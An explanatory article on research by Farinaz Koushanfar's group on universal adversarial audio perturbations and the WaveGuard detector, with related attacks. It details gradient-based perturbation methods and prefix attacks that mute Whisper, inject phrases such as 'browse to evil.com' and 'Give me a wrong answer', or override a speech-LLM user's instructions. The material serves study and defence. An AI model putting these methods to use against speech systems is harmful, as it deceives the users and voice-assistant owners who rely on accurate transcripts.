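# Farinaz Koushanfar's research on adversarial attacks and defenses for speech recognition

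## Speech recognizers, adversarial audio and the two papers

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa depend on it, as do transcription services. Like other neural networks, speech recognizers can fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong, even though they look or sound almost normal to people. In audio, the signal added to the recording is called the perturbation. Farinaz Koushanfar, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of California San Diego, is the last author of two papers on adversarial audio, one presenting an attack and the other a defense.

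Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues computed a single quiet noise that ruins the transcripts of most recordings it is added to. They presented this attack in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* at Interspeech, a speech research conference, in September 2019. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues then built a detector that alters incoming audio and checks whether the transcript changes, and tried to defeat it with an attack designed specifically against it. They presented the detector in *WaveGuard: Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples* at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2021.

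Paarth Neekhara, Shehzeen Hussain, Shlomo Dubnov, Julian McAuley and Koushanfar wrote both papers, and Prakhar Pandey joined them for the first. Both papers list Neekhara and Hussain as equal contributors. In her doctoral dissertation, *Robust and Efficient Deep Learning for Multimedia Generation and Recognition*, Hussain (2023) calls herself the "primary investigator and author" of WaveGuard and repeats that she and Neekhara shared the 2019 work equally. Koushanfar was her adviser and chaired her committee. The 2019 work also forms part of Neekhara's thesis, *Blind Spots of Neural Sequence Models*, which Dubnov advised. With two students and two advisers this closely involved, credit for the findings belongs to the team rather than to any one of them.

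Koushanfar's group, the Adaptive Computing and Embedded Systems (ACES) Lab, mostly works on making computation both secure and efficient. It lists robust machine learning under resource constraints, hardware security, intellectual property protection and privacy-preserving computing among its subjects. Its *Research* page lists the two speech papers under "Robust ML", along with a tool for finding hidden backdoors in trained models and a study of how fake videos can be altered to evade deepfake detectors.

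### From waveform to transcript

Most of the experiments in both papers target DeepSpeech, an open-source recognizer that Mozilla based on a research paper from Baidu. Mozilla has since discontinued it, and its code repository, *Project DeepSpeech*, became read-only in June 2025. Some attack research still targets it, including *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack* (2025). Its design is simple enough to follow from input to output, and the account here draws on *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018).

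A speech recognizer takes a recording as a list of whole numbers, 16,000 for each second of sound. Each number, called a sample, is the height of the sound wave at one instant, on a 16-bit scale from -32,768 to 32,767.

The first stage cuts this waveform into 50 frames per second and measures each frame's energy at different frequencies. It then condenses these measurements into a short list of mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). "Mel" refers to a frequency scale that follows human pitch perception, with finer divisions at low frequencies than at high ones.

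A recurrent neural network then processes the frames in order, carrying information forward from each frame to the next. For every frame, it outputs a probability for each letter from a to z, for the space, and for a special "blank" symbol. One second of audio produces 50 sets of probabilities, so the transcript can have at most 50 characters per second of audio.

The training data for such a network pair each recording with a sentence but don't mark when the speaker reached each letter. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) therefore considers every possible timing at once. Each timing gives every frame one symbol. CTC turns that string of symbols into text by merging each run of identical symbols into one, then deleting the blanks. With "-" for the blank, the six-frame string "aab--b" becomes "abb". The blanks between the two b's keep them from being merged.

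Many strings reduce to the same text, and CTC adds up their probabilities. Take a clip of only two frames, in which the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4 both times. Three strings reduce to the transcript "a":

- "aa", with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- "a-", with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
- "-a", with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

The transcript "a" thus has a probability of 0.84. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 0.17 here. The loss is near zero for a likely transcript and grows as the transcript becomes less likely. Real recordings have a vast number of possible strings, but dynamic programming, a standard technique, computes the sum without listing them.

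To produce a transcript, the recognizer searches for a probable text. Greedy decoding takes the single most probable string of symbols and reduces it to text. Beam search follows many candidate strings at once and usually gets closer to the most probable text.

An attacker can use gradients to alter the audio because every stage between the waveform and the CTC loss is differentiable. In training, engineers hold the audio fixed, use the chain rule to compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the network's parameters, and adjust the parameters accordingly. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and carry the same calculation back through the network and the MFCC stage to the audio samples. The resulting gradient has one entry per sample, which shows the direction to move that sample to lower or raise the loss for a given text.

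### Amplitude and loudness

An attacker who may add any sound can drown out the speaker, so results in this field mean little without a measure of how much the recording changed. Both papers use two such measures.

Maximum amplitude, or the L-infinity norm, is the largest change to any one sample. If a perturbation changes four samples by 12, -100, 45 and 0, its maximum amplitude is 100. That is about 0.3% of the largest value the 16-bit scale allows. The measure is convenient for optimization because an attacker can enforce a limit of 100 by reducing any larger change to that size.

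The same perturbation is more obvious under a whisper than under a shout, so relative loudness compares the perturbation with the speech. Carlini and Wagner define a signal's level as 20 × log₁₀ of its peak value, in decibels (dB), and subtract the speech's level from the perturbation's. If the speech peaks at 10,000 and the perturbation at 100, their levels are 80 dB and 40 dB, and the relative loudness is -40 dB. For quieter speech that peaks at 2,000, the same perturbation has a relative loudness of about -26 dB. A more negative value means a quieter perturbation relative to the speech, and every 20 dB is a factor of ten in peak value.

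Both numbers depend on a single peak and ignore which frequencies the ear notices and which sounds the speech would mask, so neither measures how noticeable the distortion is to a listener. Carlini and Wagner concede that their number may not be a perfect measure of distortion, and they invite readers to listen to the samples, as do Neekhara and colleagues.

### Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack

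The San Diego team built on a method by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, both at the University of California, Berkeley. Their attack is targeted, which means it forces the recognizer to output a phrase the attacker chooses, whereas an untargeted attack only has to make the transcript wrong. It is also a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters and can therefore compute gradients, while a black-box attacker knows neither.

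Ideally the attacker would search for the quietest perturbation that yields exactly the target phrase. But "exactly the target phrase" is a yes-or-no condition and gives an optimizer nothing to follow. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with the CTC loss, which falls gradually as the target becomes more probable. For a recording x, a perturbation δ and a target phrase t, they solved

minimize |δ|² + c · CTC-Loss(x + δ, t), while keeping the relative loudness of δ below a cap τ.

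The first term sums the squares of all the changes, which favors small ones, and the constant c sets how much weight the target phrase gets relative to quietness. The search starts with a high cap on the perturbation's loudness. Each time it finds a perturbation that works, it lowers the cap and continues, until it can't find a quieter one. The search can take up to 5,000 steps.

The attack needs so many steps because the loss is not linear. Carlini and Wagner also tried the fast gradient sign method, familiar from image attacks, which changes every input value once, by the same amount, in the direction given by the gradient. The loss dropped at first but leveled off well short of the target, which they attributed to the MFCC stage and the depth of the recurrent network. A single step could still make the transcript wrong, an early sign that untargeted attacks are easier than targeted ones.

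For the main test, they used the first 100 test recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and chose ten wrong target phrases for each. An attack counted as a success only if DeepSpeech's transcription matched the target exactly. Every attack succeeded, with the perturbation at a mean loudness of -31 dB relative to the speech, which they compare to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. At that level, the perturbation's peak is about a thirty-fifth of the speech's peak. The loudness varied widely, though, with a 95% interval from -45 dB to -15 dB. At -15 dB, the perturbation's peak is almost a fifth of the speech's, so it is hard to call inaudible.

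Carlini and Wagner then refined the attack and reduced the mean distortion to -38 dB. The CTC loss keeps raising the probability of letters that are already right, which adds unnecessary distortion. They therefore kept the timing found by the first attack and switched to a loss that stops acting on a letter once it is the most probable one in its frame. The quieter examples worked reliably only against greedy decoding. They also made DeepSpeech transcribe clips of classical music as speech, at a mean of -20 dB. Erasing words takes far less noise than writing new ones, and they made DeepSpeech transcribe spoken sentences as silence at below -45 dB.

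The main limit for an attacker is that each perturbation fits only one recording and one phrase. A single example took about an hour to compute on one graphics card, or a few minutes each when ten ran in parallel. Even with faster hardware, the method could not start until the speaker had finished, because it optimizes over the complete recording. This doesn't matter to an attacker who prepares an audio file in advance, but it prevents the method from being used to disrupt another person's live speech. Neekhara and colleagues give this as their reason for seeking a perturbation that an attacker can compute beforehand and reuse.

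The 2018 examples were also fragile. Carlini and Wagner reported that they stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded again, and that a little random noise could erase the target phrase even when ordinary recordings withstood it. WaveGuard relies on the same kind of instability. But Carlini and Wagner also built one example that withstood added noise, by making the perturbation roughly 10 dB louder, and others that withstood MP3 compression, by making it roughly 15 dB louder.

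They closed with a list of open questions, including whether there is a universal perturbation for audio, one that works on most recordings. They had in mind a perturbation that would make any recording transcribe as a chosen phrase. The San Diego team studied the untargeted version, with no chosen phrase.

### Scoring a ruined transcript

Judging a targeted attack is easy, since the phrase either appears or it does not. An untargeted attack needs a threshold, because nearly any noise will cost a recognizer a letter somewhere. Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks on speech usually uninteresting for this reason: turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" does an attacker little good. Neekhara and colleagues accept the point and answer it by demanding far more damage. (The attacker need not be a villain, either. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, use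 adversarial audio to protect speakers from eavesdroppers who run their calls through a recognizer.)

Their metric is the character error rate (CER), the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one transcript into another, divided by a transcript's length. In the 2019 paper, an attack counts as successful only if the CER between the transcripts of the clean and perturbed recordings exceeds 0.5. "Turn off the lights" has 19 characters, including spaces, so an attack needs at least ten edits (10/19, or 0.53) to succeed, since nine give a CER of only 0.47.

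That threshold is high, and it doesn't account for meaning. If the recognizer outputs "turn on the lights" instead, two character edits have reversed the command, but the CER is only 0.11 and the attack counts as a failure. The success rates in the 2019 paper therefore measure how often a transcript becomes unreadable and leave out small errors that could do harm. Most later papers use the word error rate (WER), which counts edits to whole words. The reversed command has one wrong word in four, a WER of 0.25.

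The two San Diego papers divide the number of character edits by different lengths. The 2019 paper uses the length of the original transcript, while WaveGuard, by Hussain and colleagues, uses the length of the longer transcript. If a recognizer turns "yes" into "yes please", which takes seven insertions, the 2019 formula gives 7/3, or 2.33, and the WaveGuard formula gives 7/10, or 0.7. The 2019 value can go well above 1 when a perturbation makes the recognizer output extra text, but the WaveGuard value never exceeds 1. The two formulas give the same result whenever the new transcript is no longer than the original.

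## One perturbation that disrupts most recordings

Neekhara and colleagues looked for a single list of numbers, v, that an attacker could compute once and then add to any recording. Write C(x) for the transcript that the recognizer produces from a recording x. The vector v has to meet two conditions:

- Every sample of v stays below a cap ε, so ‖v‖∞ < ε.
- For a recording x drawn at random, CER(C(x), C(x + v)) exceeds 0.5 with a probability of at least δ.

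The cap keeps the noise quiet, and δ is the success rate the attacker wants. Both transcripts come from the recognizer, so the score measures how much v changes the output, whether or not the original output was accurate. The attacker therefore needs recordings but no human transcripts.

The vector v has a fixed length of 150,000 samples, a little over nine seconds. The attacker cuts it to fit a shorter recording and pads it with zeros for a longer one, so the end of the longer recording is unchanged. This should seldom matter in Mozilla's Common Voice collection, which then held 582 hours in 400,000 recordings, an average of just over five seconds each.

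### The precedent in images

The goal and the outline of the method come from work on image classifiers. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed that adding the same faint pattern to different photographs makes a classifier change its label for most of them. They changed no pixel value by more than 10, when the largest value in an image is typically about 250. The pattern changed the labels of 78% to 94% of images that were not used to compute it, depending on which of six networks they attacked.

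Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern doesn't already fool the network on an image, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that does, adds it to the pattern, and brings the result back within the limit. It makes further passes until the pattern fools enough of the images.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the geometry of decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of all images where the network's label changes, to explain why one perturbation can work on many images. These boundaries are correlated near different images, so the same direction leads across many of them. With only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 categories, they found a perturbation that fooled one network on more than 30% of new images.

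For the inner step they used DeepFool, an algorithm that estimates the shortest path from an image to the nearest decision boundary. This suits a classifier that gives each image one label, because crossing any boundary counts as a success. Neekhara and colleagues say DeepFool does not work for speech recognizers because they make a separate decision in every frame. Crossing one boundary might change a single letter, or nothing once CTC has merged repeats and deleted blanks. To push the CER above 0.5, the attack has to cross many boundaries at once.

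### Building the perturbation

In place of the shortest route, Neekhara and colleagues used the CTC loss, in the opposite direction from Carlini and Wagner. The Berkeley attack lowers the loss of a phrase the attacker wants. The universal attack raises the loss of the transcript that the recognizer would otherwise have produced. For a training recording xᵢ and the current vector v, it looks for an extra change r that solves

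minimize c · ‖r‖² − CTC-Loss(xᵢ + v + r, C(xᵢ)), while keeping every sample of v + r within the cap ε.

The first term keeps the extra change small. The second rewards any change that makes the original transcript improbable, whatever text takes its place. The full procedure runs as follows:

1. Start with v at zero.
2. Add v to the next training recording and transcribe the result. If the CER is already above 0.5, go on to the next recording.
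3. Otherwise, compute the gradient back through the network and the MFCC stage, and move each sample of r by a fixed step of 5 in the direction that improves the objective. Clip any sample that goes past the cap. Repeat until the CER passes 0.5.
4. Add r to v and clip the sum to the cap.
5. After a full pass, measure the success rate on a set of validation recordings. Stop if it has reached δ, and otherwise make another pass.

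Step 3 applies the fast gradient sign method in many small steps. With a cap of 200, a sample needs at least 40 steps to go from zero to the limit. Each recording moves v in its own direction, and clipping can undo part of what earlier recordings contributed, so the algorithm may need several passes. It is not guaranteed to find the quietest or most damaging vector possible.

### Results on DeepSpeech

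The team computed v from 5,000 randomly chosen Common Voice recordings and tested it on the collection's validation set. They then ran the same test recordings, with the same vectors added, through a second recognizer, based on a network design called WaveNet.

| Maximum amplitude | Mean relative loudness | DeepSpeech success | DeepSpeech mean CER | WaveNet success | WaveNet mean CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
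| 100 | -41.86 dB | 56.13% | 0.64 | not reported | not reported |
| 150 | -38.34 dB | 72.49% | 0.82 | 26.97% | 0.37 |
| 200 | -35.84 dB | 80.47% | 0.95 | 31.18% | 0.40 |
| 300 | -32.32 dB | 89.06% | 1.11 | 42.05% | 0.47 |
| 400 | -29.82 dB | 88.24% | 1.07 | 63.28% | 0.60 |

On DeepSpeech, the success rates for the training recordings are within three percentage points of these, so v exploits something about the recognizer and isn't just fitted to the 5,000 training clips. The team also used validation recordings to decide when to stop, and they don't say whether these overlap with the test recordings. Any overlap would slightly inflate the results. A mean CER above 1 implies that some of the ruined transcripts are longer than the originals. The slight drop in success from amplitude 300 to 400 must come from the search, since any vector within the lower limit is also within the higher one.

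At amplitude 300, the mean relative loudness of about -32 dB means that the speech peaks about 41 times higher than the perturbation, at roughly 12,000 on a scale that ends at 32,767. Neekhara and colleagues call the perturbation "quasi-imperceptible" and repeat Carlini and Wagner's comparison with the background noise of a quiet room. That description is generous, because in a recording that peaks at 3,000, the same perturbation reaches a tenth of the speech's peak, only 20 dB below it. The perturbation also continues through the pauses between words, where there is no speech to cover it. The team did not report a listening test.

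As a control, the team added uniform random noise with the same maximum amplitude and found that it succeeded far less often than the universal perturbation. This supports the geometric explanation, in which the direction of the change matters more than its size. But the two signals had the same peak amplitude, not necessarily the same energy. Most samples of uniform noise fall well below the maximum, while a perturbation built by repeated steps and clipping can stay near it almost everywhere. The perturbation could therefore have up to 4.8 dB more energy than the noise, which might explain some of the difference in success rate.

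A later experiment on a newer recognizer shows that a perturbation's direction matters, not just its energy. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) computed a universal perturbation against Wav2Vec 2.0, a widely used model from 2020, and scaled it to one hundredth of the speech's energy. They added it to a three-second window of each recording. The word error rate rose from 2% to between 10% and 18.5%, depending on where the window was placed, while white noise of equal energy changed it by no more than 0.2 percentage points. The damage is much milder than on DeepSpeech, but the two results are hard to compare because Xie and colleagues left the rest of each recording clean and optimized the perturbation directly, without the recording-by-recording loop.

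Two figures in the text of the 2019 paper do not agree with its table. In discussing random noise, Neekhara and colleagues give the success rate at amplitude 100 as 65%, but the table lists 57.46% for the training recordings and 56.13% for the test recordings. They also write that 1,000 training recordings are enough for a success rate of 80.47%, exactly the rate the table lists for amplitude 200 in the main experiment, which used 5,000. Training sets of such different sizes are unlikely to give the same rate to two decimal places, so one of these attributions is probably a mistake. Neither discrepancy changes the main finding, but the claim that 1,000 recordings suffice is less secure than the rest.

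### Transfer to recognizers the attacker cannot inspect

Computing v requires white-box access, but if v also works on other recognizers, an attacker can compute it on an open model and use it against a closed one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found that an image perturbation computed on one network fooled each of five others at least 53% of the time.

The attack also disrupts WaveNet, with success rising from 26.97% at amplitude 150 to 63.28% at 400, and Neekhara and colleagues conclude that it transfers "to a significant extent". This evidence is weaker than it looks because they give no random-noise control for WaveNet, so we can't tell how much of the damage plain noise of the same amplitude would have done. Between amplitudes 300 and 400, the attack stopped improving on DeepSpeech but gained 21 points on WaveNet, which gives some reason to suspect that WaveNet was partly reacting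 to the amount of noise.

Jin and colleagues later tried the 2019 method on commercial services, using nearly the same rule for success (a CER of at least 50%). It succeeded on 31% of recordings with Google's service, 32% with Amazon's, 58% with Alibaba's and 75% with iFlytek's. All four had a CER below 4% on clean audio. The method succeeded on 24% of recordings with Whisper-large-v3, an open recognizer from OpenAI. An attacker without inside knowledge of a recognizer can thus expect to disrupt some recordings, but the share depends heavily on the target.

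Architecture seems to be a large part of the reason. Xie and colleagues also used Wav2Vec 2.0 to compute a separate perturbation for each recording. These perturbations raised the word error rate of HuBERT, another model that uses CTC, from about 2% to as much as 19%, but had almost no effect on a small version of Whisper, which does not use CTC.

### From a blanket of noise to a short prefix

The 2019 perturbation has to overlap the speech it disrupts, and in all of the team's tests it began at the first sample of the recording. To disrupt live speech, an attacker would have to play it for as long as the person talked. Newer recognizers can be attacked more easily.

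Whisper writes a transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and finishes by producing a special token that marks the end of the text. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) computed a 0.64-second sound that makes this end marker the most probable first token. When an attacker places the sound before a recording, Whisper stops before writing a word.

They computed one such prefix for each of eight versions of Whisper, and each silenced its model on more than 97% of test recordings. A random prefix had no effect. The few recordings that were still transcribed tended to be long, and their transcripts shrank from an average of 75 words to 11 on the smallest version of Whisper and from 43 to 25 on the medium one. The prefixes also worked on more than 90% of recordings from three other speech collections. The prefixes are louder than the 2019 perturbations, with a cap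 equivalent to about 655 on the 16-bit scale, and probably sound like a short burst of static. Their main weakness is that a prefix computed for one version of Whisper is unlikely to work on another.

According to *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026), a prefix can affect the whole transcript in a model like Whisper because the opening sound shapes the first tokens, which influence everything that follows. In a CTC recognizer such as DeepSpeech, a short stretch of sound mainly affects the text near it. On this account, an attack on DeepSpeech has to cover the whole recording, as the 2019 perturbation does.

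The same researchers used prefixes of about a second to make any recording transcribe as a chosen phrase, as Carlini and Wagner had originally asked for. On eight recent models with this kind of decoder, the transcript became exactly "OK Google, browse to evil.com" for 84% to nearly 100% of recordings. On those eight and five CTC models, they could also insert a phrase at the start while leaving the rest of the transcript mostly intact. The prefixes still worked when played from a loudspeaker 10 to 20 centimeters from the victim's laptop. In one demonstration, a prefix inserted "Give me a wrong answer" before a question about the capital of the United States, and the voice assistant answered "Albuquerque." Liu and colleagues needed white-box access to compute the prefixes and left commercial services to future work.

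Speech language models, which join a speech encoder to a large language model and follow written instructions about the audio, have the same weakness. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio withstood a 0.64-second muting prefix, but a 3.2-second one silenced it almost every time. IBM's Granite-Speech held up better. The 3.2-second prefix muted it on 98.5% of recordings with greedy decoding but 46% with beam search.

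Another prefix overrode the user's instructions. When the user asked for a French translation, Qwen2-Audio transcribed the speech in English instead, almost as accurately as if the user had asked for a transcription. Ma and colleagues also made prefixes that target only some speakers. One silenced 92% of recordings of women and 15% of recordings of men, so an attacker could make a service fail mainly for one group. These attacks also require access to the model's parameters.

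### Universal perturbations as protection for callers

The same technique can protect a speaker from an eavesdropper who uses speech recognition. *Stop Bugging Me! Evading Modern-Day Wiretapping Using Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes how two people on an internet call can fool a wiretapper's recognizer. A universal perturbation suits this purpose because the software can add it without waiting for the caller's words.

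Jin and colleagues designed their system, AudioShield, for such calls. They criticize the 2019 method for assuming white-box access, when a caller doesn't know which recognizer an eavesdropper runs, and for adding noise that is too harsh for the person at the other end of the line. When 49 listeners rated the audio quality from 1 to 5, the 2019 method averaged 1.56 and AudioShield 2.91. Such scores depend on the amplitude of the perturbation, but 1.56 is hard to reconcile with the description "quasi-imperceptible".

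AudioShield uses an encoder to compress speech into a list of numbers, the latent code. It adds the same universal perturbation to every recording's code, rather than adding noise to the waveform, and a decoder turns the result back into sound. The resulting change to the waveform is different for every recording and sounds more like altered speech than hiss. Jin and colleagues computed the perturbation on DeepSpeech2, a successor to DeepSpeech, and trained it to imitate the features of a spoken phrase such as "open the door", hoping that other recognizers would respond to those features too.

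AudioShield succeeded on 78% to 91% of recordings across the four commercial services, and on 85% with Whisper-large-v3. But it adds more delay than the 2019 method. Passing the speech through the encoder and decoder took about 0.4 seconds in a live test, whereas adding a precomputed waveform, as in 2019, took 6 milliseconds.

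## WaveGuard: detecting an attack by altering the audio

WaveGuard relies on the fragility that Carlini and Wagner had noticed in their own adversarial examples. It transcribes a recording x, applies a transformation g such as heavy compression, and transcribes the altered copy g(x). It flags the recording as adversarial if

CER(C(x), C(g(x))) > t,

where C(x) is again the transcript of x, t is a threshold, and the CER uses the longer transcript's length.

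Hussain and colleagues hypothesize that a recognizer's output stays stable when g alters benign speech but not when g alters adversarial audio. The attacker's perturbation is faint and precisely tuned, so the error that g introduces can drown it out. The speech is much stronger and usually remains recognizable.

Suppose someone asks "what time is it", and the recognizer transcribes the altered copy as "what dime is it". One edit in 15 characters gives a CER of 0.07. Now suppose an attacker has added a perturbation that makes the recognizer output "open the door". The transformation destroys the perturbation, so the recognizer transcribes the altered copy as "what time is it". Turning one transcript into the other takes 11 edits, which gives a CER of 11/15, or 0.73. With a threshold of 0.33, one of the values the team used, WaveGuard accepts the first recording and flags the second.

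WaveGuard would have flagged the recording even if the altered copy had been transcribed as gibberish, because the two transcripts would still have differed. This makes detecting an attack easier than recovering the original transcript. Hussain and colleagues note that earlier researchers had tried quantization and downsampling for recovery and found them ineffective. Others had already used audio preprocessing to detect a single targeted attack. WaveGuard's designers tested the idea on more attacks, and then on an attacker who knows about the defense. Because the rule only compares transcripts, it works with any recognizer and requires no retraining.

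### Five transformations

The three simplest transformations work directly on the waveform or its frequencies.

- **Quantization** rounds each sample to one of a small number of levels. With 6 bits there are 64 levels, so evenly spaced levels on the 16-bit scale are 1,024 apart. The rounding can move a sample by up to 512, more than most of the perturbations in these papers.
- **Downsampling and upsampling** reduces the recording from 16,000 samples per second to 6,000, then fills in the missing samples by interpolation. A signal with 6,000 samples per second can't represent frequencies above 3,000 Hz, so that part of the sound is lost.
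- **Shelf filtering** turns down the highest and lowest frequencies without removing them entirely. It finds the median "center of mass" of the recording's frequencies and reduces everything above 1.5 times that value or below a tenth of it. For a center of 1,500 Hz, the cutoffs are 2,250 Hz and 150 Hz.

The other two reduce the recording to a compact description of speech and build new audio from that description. Mel spectrogram extraction and inversion takes six steps:

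1. Cut the waveform into short overlapping frames and split each frame into its frequencies. Every frequency has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of the wave in its cycle).
2. Discard the phase.
3. Combine the magnitudes into 80 bands on the mel scale, and take logarithms to approximate how people perceive loudness. This step discards differences between neighboring frequencies in the same band, especially at high frequencies.
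4. To return to audio, undo the logarithms and estimate the original magnitudes from the 80 bands.
5. Estimate the missing phase. The Griffin-Lim algorithm, one option, starts with a guess, converts the result to sound and back, keeps the new phase, restores the known magnitudes, and repeats.
6. Convert the magnitudes and estimated phase into a waveform.

This disturbs an attack even though DeepSpeech also reduces audio to mel-based features. Steps 4 and 5 produce only estimates, so the features the recognizer computes from the rebuilt waveform differ from those of the original.

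Linear predictive coding (LPC) uses a simple model of the human voice, in which a source (the vocal cords, or rushing air) passes through a filter (the throat and mouth). The model predicts each sample from the p samples before it:

x(n) = a₁x(n−1) + a₂x(n−2) + … + aₚx(n−p) + e(n)

The coefficients a₁ to aₚ describe the filter, and e(n) is the source, the part of the sample that the prediction leaves unexplained. WaveGuard uses p = 20 and proceeds as follows:

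1. Cut the recording into windows of 25 milliseconds (400 samples), each overlapping the next by half.
2. In each window, use linear regression to find the 20 coefficients that make the average squared value of e(n) as small as possible.
3. Discard e(n), which carries the pitch of the voice and any detail the filter missed.
4. Pass random noise through the filter in place of e(n), and join the windows.

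The result should resemble a whisper, because the filter preserves the resonances that distinguish speech sounds but the noise has no pitch. A perturbation can survive LPC only if it changes the filter coefficients, which means changing the phonetic content of the speech.

### How much to compress

Every transformation except the shelf filter has a setting that controls how much information it removes. If g removes too little, the perturbation survives and both transcripts contain the attacker's phrase. At the extreme, quantizing 16-bit audio to 16 bits changes nothing, so the CER is zero for every recording. If g removes too much, it also garbles unattacked speech and changes the transcripts.

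Hussain and colleagues tested the transformations at a range of settings against Carlini and Wagner's attack. They compared the settings by AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which measures a detector's performance over all possible thresholds. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1.0, and guessing gives 0.5. Most transformations worked best at intermediate settings. The mel method worked with a wide range of band counts, possibly because estimating the phase distorts the audio regardless of the number of bands.

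The same trade-off appears with neural audio codecs, which use trained networks to compress sound. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tested them against projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps under an amplitude cap. With the cap at a thousandth of the speech's peak, PGD raised the word error rate of a small Whisper model from 5% to 38%. Three neural codecs at moderate settings lowered it to between 9% and 11%. Too much compression made recognition worse. MP3 at its lowest bitrate raised Wav2Vec 2.0's error rate on attacked speech from 10% to 17.5%, adding more errors than the attack had. The advantage of intermediate codec settings largely disappeared when the attacker took the codec into account.

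### Results on four attacks

The main test used the same 100 Common Voice recordings that Carlini and Wagner had used. Hussain and colleagues made adversarial versions of them with four attacks, none of which was designed to evade WaveGuard.

Two of the attacks, Carlini and Wagner's and the team's own universal perturbation from 2019, were aimed at DeepSpeech. The other two, from a 2019 paper by Yao Qin, Nicholas Carlini and others, were aimed at Lingvo, a Google recognizer. Qin's imperceptible attack hides the perturbation under the speech by exploiting masking, in which a loud sound prevents people from hearing quieter sounds at nearby frequencies. Qin's robust attack simulates room acoustics while computing the perturbation, so that the perturbation can still work when played through a loudspeaker. For the three targeted attacks, the team chose target phrases at random from a set of four,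 including "browse to evil dot com".

The researchers set the thresholds using 50 other recordings and adversarial versions of them. The table shows the share of adversarial and benign recordings that WaveGuard classified correctly, and the average time each transformation took on a CPU.

| Transformation | Threshold (DeepSpeech / Lingvo) | Carlini and Wagner | Qin, imperceptible | Qin, robust | Universal | Time |
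|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down- and upsampling, 6,000 Hz | 0.48 / 0.48 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0.148 s |
| Quantization, 6 bits | 0.44 / 0.26 | 98.5% | 99% | 95% | 88% | 0.001 s |
| Shelf filtering | 0.32 / 0.31 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 86% | 0.035 s |
| Mel, 80 bands | 0.33 / 0.31 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 0.569 s |
| LPC, 20 coefficients | 0.38 / 0.46 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% | 0.781 s |

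Detection accuracy was 95% to 100% on the targeted attacks but only 83% to 92% on the universal perturbation. A targeted attack replaces the speaker's words with an unrelated phrase, so destroying the perturbation changes most of the transcript. The universal perturbation garbles the original words without aiming for a particular phrase, and the result can still resemble the transcript of the altered copy. In one of the team's samples, the attacked recording was transcribed as "there ae little ied ne callyuack" and the LPC copy as "litwoted no col yo back", which shares many of the same letters.

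The attacks didn't always work, which complicates the comparison. The universal perturbation pushed the CER above 0.5 on 81% of recordings, and Qin's robust attack produced its target phrase on only 47%. Hussain and colleagues don't say whether they excluded the failed attacks from the detection test. If they included them, some "adversarial" recordings in the universal test had transcripts close to those of the original audio, and failing to flag them lowered WaveGuard's score.

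Unlike in 2019, the researchers computed the universal perturbation on the same 100 recordings they used for evaluation. The WaveGuard result therefore doesn't show how well the detector works against a universal perturbation applied to new speech, and it's unclear whether the overlap made detection easier or harder.

The sample transcripts show why quantization scored lower on Qin's robust attack. The attack made Lingvo output "hey google cancel my medical appointment", which quantization changed to "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment". The two transcripts differ by six edits in 43 characters, a CER of 0.14, well below the threshold of 0.26. WaveGuard would have accepted this recording with quantization, even though the other four transformations broke up the phrase.

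WaveGuard has to transcribe each recording twice. On the same processor, DeepSpeech took an average of 2.54 seconds per recording and Lingvo 4.21 seconds. If the two transcriptions run in parallel, the only added delay is the time for the transformation, at most 0.78 seconds, but the amount of computation for transcription still doubles.

### Why false alarms matter

The test used equal numbers of adversarial and benign recordings, whereas a voice assistant receives almost entirely benign ones. If 1 command in 10,000 is adversarial, a detector that catches all of these but also flags 1% of benign commands would flag 100 adversarial commands and 9,999 benign ones in every million. About 99% of its alarms would be false, and users would soon learn to ignore them.

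Hussain and colleagues recognize this and write that systems for the public need an extremely low false-alarm rate. They report that WaveGuard could still detect a very high share of Carlini and Wagner's attacks and Qin's imperceptible attacks at thresholds that produced no false alarms. But zero false alarms in 100 benign recordings is weak evidence of a low rate. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would produce no false alarms in 100 recordings more than a third of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of benign recordings, preferably with the background noise and range of accents of everyday use.

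### Tests by other researchers

Other researchers have since tried WaveGuard, or the same kinds of transformation, on attacks its designers did not test. In the studies below, the attackers did not optimize their audio to get past the defense.

Wu and Rajan (2022), in *Catch Me If You Can*, used masking differently from Qin. They calculated which parts of a recording listeners can't hear, then either amplified them to the edge of audibility or deleted them. The attack requires no knowledge of the recognizer and takes about three seconds per recording. WaveGuard's AUC on these attacks was between 0.52 and 0.56, barely better than guessing.

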